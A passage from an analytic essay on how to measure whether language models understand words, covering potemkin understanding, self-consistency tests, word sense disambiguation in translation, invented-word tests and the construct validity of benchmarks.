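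Word-level scores are therefore almost irrelevant to whether a model's words refer, since Luke would fail any quiz about Peano and still refer to him by using his name. Hypernym tests may be an exception. They measure basic inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", and a speaker may have to draw some of these before we can say that the speaker is using the word at all. Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason in principle why a model could not learn such inferences from text.

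### From definition to use

One can also set reference aside and ask whether a system uses a word as its test answers would suggest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and a question or two will expose it.

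To state this exactly, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every question in the keystone set S correctly must therefore have the right concept. A language model may misinterpret concepts in ways that no person does, and so can answer all of those questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the story about Potemkin.

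They took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples of the concept, produce an example under set conditions, and edit a text so that it became or ceased to be an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme. The error rates, in percent, include these:

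| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| all seven models | 28 | 40 | 40 |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50% in the first column. Mancoridis and colleagues double the figures in that column so that guessing counts as 100%, which makes their published average 55%. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling, but it also halves the figures in the other two columns, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

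The post's better objection is that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study did not test people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by trying a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. This strengthens the evidence for a gap between defining and applying, but without human scores it is unclear how far the gap is specific to models.

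The results may also not extend to everyday words. Writing a rhyming poem or designing a game with a dominant strategy takes skill beyond knowing what the term means. Models did much better when Meconi and colleagues asked them to use ordinary words in new sentences or to explain them freely, a task on which one model's answers were correct up to 98% of the time.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran related tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In two of these tests, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether its answer was an example of the concept. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with itself, the models averaged 0.89 for examples and 0.67 for non-examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. A similar check in the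 2025 study averaged 0.78 on the same scale for examples and non-examples combined. The comparison shows no clear progress, but the studies used different concepts and the newer one also included some older models.

However, when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of them. Ten models are few for such a comparison, but the finding makes sense because a model can apply a wrong idea consistently.

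Recognising a correct definition can also be easier than noticing a defective one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 falsified definitions that every tested model accepted. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model rejected. One of these definitions described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. The reasoning models may have filled in the missing words, as a charitable human reader might. These counts show that such errors occur but do not measure how common they are. A standard test of word senses would not reveal these errors, because its wrong options are accurate definitions of other senses.

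### Rare senses in translation, and invented words

Translation is a more practical test of use, because the translator has to choose a sense without seeing a list. DiBiMT, introduced in 2022 and described again in a 2025 study, consists of English sentences that each contain an ambiguous word, with human-checked good and bad translations of that word. A system that translates a "shot" of whisky with the word for an injection has chosen the wrong sense, even if it would have picked the right one from a list. The target languages include Chinese, German, Italian, Russian and Slovene.

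Navigli reports that GPT-4 translated the ambiguous word suitably about 70% of the time on average, and about 60% in some languages. Systems often went wrong when the word had one of its less common meanings. They could still score well on BLEU, a standard measure that compares short sequences of words with a reference translation, because one wrong noun changes few of the sequences. DiBiMT comes close to what Kilgarriff wanted from a contest, since the senses that matter are the ones that need different translations. But a system may understand the English and still fail because it does not know the right word in the other language.

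In 2024 Yae and colleagues tested how much models depend on already knowing the word. They replaced the ambiguous word in each sentence with an invented one and kept the original word's senses as the options. In a made-up example, "He drank a shot of whisky" becomes "He drank a blick of whisky", and the model must still choose among the senses of "shot". GPT-4's accuracy was about 70% with real words and about 56% with invented ones. Smaller models fell below 40%, barely better than guessing.

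Unlike the most-frequent-sense baseline, which ignores the sentence, the invented-word test leaves the model only the sentence and the definitions. GPT-4 scored 56%, so it could infer a good deal from these alone. Navigli takes the drop as a sign that models rely partly on prior knowledge of words and of how common their senses are. Using that knowledge is reasonable when the sentence leaves some doubt. People would lose this information too, so judging how much of the drop is a weakness of the model would require human scores on the same items.

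Both results are for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The leading 2026 models score much higher, but they were tested on real English words, so their scores don't measure how well they would do with invented words or in translation.

### Construct validity

Psychologists, who often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models and define it as how far a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates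 of uncertainty to compare results.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which one can use to assess the English all-words test of word senses in its 2026 revision:

| Recommendation | How the test does |
|---|---|
| define what is being measured | clear for "choosing the right WordNet sense", unclear for "understanding words" |
| measure nothing else | the order of the options hardly matters, but the list supplies definitions the model might not know |
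| use representative items | the items come from real texts, so rare senses are few |
| acknowledge the limits of reused data | revisers documented their changes and scored the same answers on old and new keys |
| prepare for contamination | the texts and old labels have been public for years, but fresh sentences gave no sign that GPT-4o had relied on memory |
| use statistics to compare models | the 2026 study gives a confidence interval for the gap between the top two models |
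| analyse the errors | experts have separated serious errors from borderline ones, and lexicographers have reviewed disputed labels |
| justify the test's validity | there is little evidence that the score predicts performance in translation or writing |

The test is a good measure of how well systems choose WordNet senses in English. The case that it measures understanding is much weaker, because two systems with nearly the same score can differ greatly in what else they can do with the words. On an earlier version of the test, ConSeC scored about as well as GPT-4o, but ConSeC can only select definitions, while GPT-4o can also explain a word and use it in a new sentence.

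*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks. Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from those on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). There is some evidence of convergent validity. Yae and colleagues also asked models whether a proposed sense was true or false, and GPT-4 came first on both this task, with nearly 77%, and the multiple-choice one. The overall ranking of the models was consistent across the tests. But larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the same ranking would appear if both tests mainly measured general ability. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that sense scores are better than arithmetic scores at predicting, for example, how accurately models translate ambiguous words.

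### Word senses as a diagnostic

In a 2026 survey, Navigli considers whether word sense disambiguation is still needed. Translation programs and chatbots no longer need a separate component for it, because language models resolve most ambiguities while doing other tasks. Navigli accepts this but argues for keeping the tests to diagnose where a model mishandles word meaning. The overall score for a poor translation does not show whether the cause was grammar, style or a misread word. A test item about one word in one sentence isolates the misread word, so a tester can check whether such errors cluster in rare senses or in particular subjects or languages.

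Navigli recommends that researchers report results separately for rare senses and specialised subjects, extend the tests beyond English, and examine which sense a model uses when it writes or translates. Examining writing and translation would also address the gap between choosing a word's definition and using the word. These changes would make the tests more useful whichever theory of meaning is right, because a mistranslation is an error under any of them.

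The survey also concludes that language models "do not model ambiguity in a well-grounded way", but its evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Errors on rare senses show a bias towards common ones, which a system could have with or without any connection to the world. Human annotators appear to have had the same bias when they labelled SemCor. Much of the evidence also concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made far more errors on ordinary English text than the best models of mid-2026 do. The case for a diagnostic now depends more on rare senses, translation and languages other than English, where researchers have tested the newest models less thoroughly.
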